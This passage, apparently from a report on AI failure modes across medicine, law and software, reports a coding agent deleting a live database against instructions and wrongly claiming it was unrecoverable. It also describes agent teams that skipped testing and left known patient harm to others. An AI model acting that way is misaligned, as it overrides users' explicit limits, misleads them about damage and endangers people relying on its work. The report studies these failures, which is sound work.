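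This is the clearest evidence that AI displaces conversation between colleagues. The share of code changes that received comments fell by almost half, and developers use those comments both to find errors and to learn each other's code. They may have moved some of that discussion to channels the study did not cover.

Software also differs from most clinical documentation in how much there is to review. A scribe writes one note per visit, so doctors have more notes to read only if they see more patients. The amount of code an agent can propose has no such limit. Doctors are therefore more likely to over-rely on scribes out of habit, while developers are more likely to over-rely on coding agents because they have too much code to review. A hospital that lets agents propose orders would be closer to the software company's situation.

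### When an agent damages a live system

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent's output also wrongly stated that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

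The agent's violation of its instructions was a component fault, but the harm also required a setup that let a tool under test alter live data. None of the ten failure modes describes this well, because ordinary health software does not take actions of its own that its user has forbidden. The remedy, however, resembles an older one. Like the old VA software that refused invalid orders, Replit's new barrier does not depend on anyone noticing the mistake in time.

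Agents have caused similar damage in tests. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers spent several weeks trying to make autonomous agents misbehave in a live laboratory, and recorded destructive actions that affected whole systems. Neither case shows how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

### Nine agents and an unsafe program

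Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a model that behaves well alone still does so in a team. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would push the average cost to at least $1,445. Each program therefore showed how the agents that built it had weighed safety against money.

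Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders running on the same model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested. It was about 36 points with Opus 4.7, about 35 with Opus 4.6, and five or less with the two less capable models.

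The pattern partly reversed in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models lost 12 to 17. These results are the most direct evidence that teams of models won't necessarily have fewer interaction failures as the models improve. A good result on one task is also weak evidence of how models will do on another.

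To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. Accounting for those three behaviours removed 84% of the difference between a single agent and a team on the sepsis task. The model that read the transcripts could see how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one model.

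Each agent stuck to its own part of the job, as agents are usually instructed to do. The same model did better when it had the whole job, so this comes close to being purely a failure of interaction between agents. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility, and junior doctors in Philadelphia showed something like it when they left allergy checks to the pharmacists.

The results should worry any hospital that plans to have one agent check another's work:

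- **Mutual review:** it did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were colleagues, dedicated agents or the manager, and even when their instructions emphasised safety.
- **A group chat:** it helped somewhat with two of the stronger models on the sepsis task.
- **A safety lead and a safety document:** together they worked best. One coder had the authority to change any file to make the whole program safe, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

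In the successful remedy, the lead restored testing and repair, while the document seems to have made the agents' decisions more cautious without increasing testing. A similar remedy worked when agents wrote consulting proposals, where an independent ethics lead raised the score of one model's teams above the single agent's.

The experiments tested only five models, all from Anthropic, and used synthetic patients and tasks that forced a conflict real projects can often avoid. A team whose program treated fewer patients also came closer to its budget, which was one of its two goals. The researchers treated the single agent's choice as the right one, which is easier to defend for sepsis, where a missed case can kill, than for news.

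### Which failures need a hospital

Evidence from outside medicine covers some failure modes well and others hardly at all.

| Failure mode | Closest evidence from law, software or agent teams |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | More than 800 court cases over AI-invented material from licensed lawyers |
| Copied error | False descriptions kept in the corrected Delaware brief |
| Displaced conversation | Fewer written comments from human code reviewers |
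| Workaround | A US Justice Department lawyer who put confidential documents into a public AI tool, against policy |
| Fragmented view | Agent teams in which nobody tested the whole program |
| Lost handoff | Agents that noticed harm and left it to others |
| Silent change | Possibly the prosecutor's AI search answer |
| Skill loss | Concern, but no measurement |
| Wrong selection, ignored warnings | None found |

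Over-reliance also occurs outside hospitals. It has appeared among lawyers who had time to read, faced a personal penalty for not reading and had an opponent looking for their mistakes. The Justice Department case, which Brinsa also describes, closely resembles British GPs' use of unofficial chatbots. Two of the documents were under a court's protective order, so this workaround exposed other people's confidential information as well as bypassing a rule.

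Wrong selection may depend more on hospital conditions. A doctor sees many patients a day, opens near-identical charts and gets interrupted while entering orders. A lawyer may spend weeks on one case with the client's name on every page. The closest risk in software work is choosing a live system instead of a test copy, which a technical barrier can prevent. Hospitals can't put the same kind of barrier between patients' charts, because any doctor may need to open any chart in an emergency.

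Lost handoffs also do more damage where work changes hands several times a day and can't wait. The psychiatrist in Spokane had every reason to think his order had been sent, whereas a programmer can see that a code change is still waiting for review. Court deadlines create a milder form of this problem, as they did for the Delaware lawyer with the last-minute brief. Offices without shifts could face the same conditions as hospitals if they use AI agents that hand work to one another.

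Software companies may be creating the kind of steady stream of warnings that leads people to ignore them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of the comments on code changes. Nobody has measured how many of those comments developers read. The most likely explanation for most of the gaps in the table is that no one has looked, since researchers have yet to shadow lawyers or programmers the way Ash's team shadowed hospital staff.

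Skill loss seems to be the failure that people outside medicine worry about most and have studied least. Hicks reports that 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, used AI at work this year, up from 80% last year. Some law schools, including Berkeley, now bar it for most coursework. It would be worth comparing their graduates with those of schools that allow it, because the two groups will have had very different amounts of practice at reading cases unaided.
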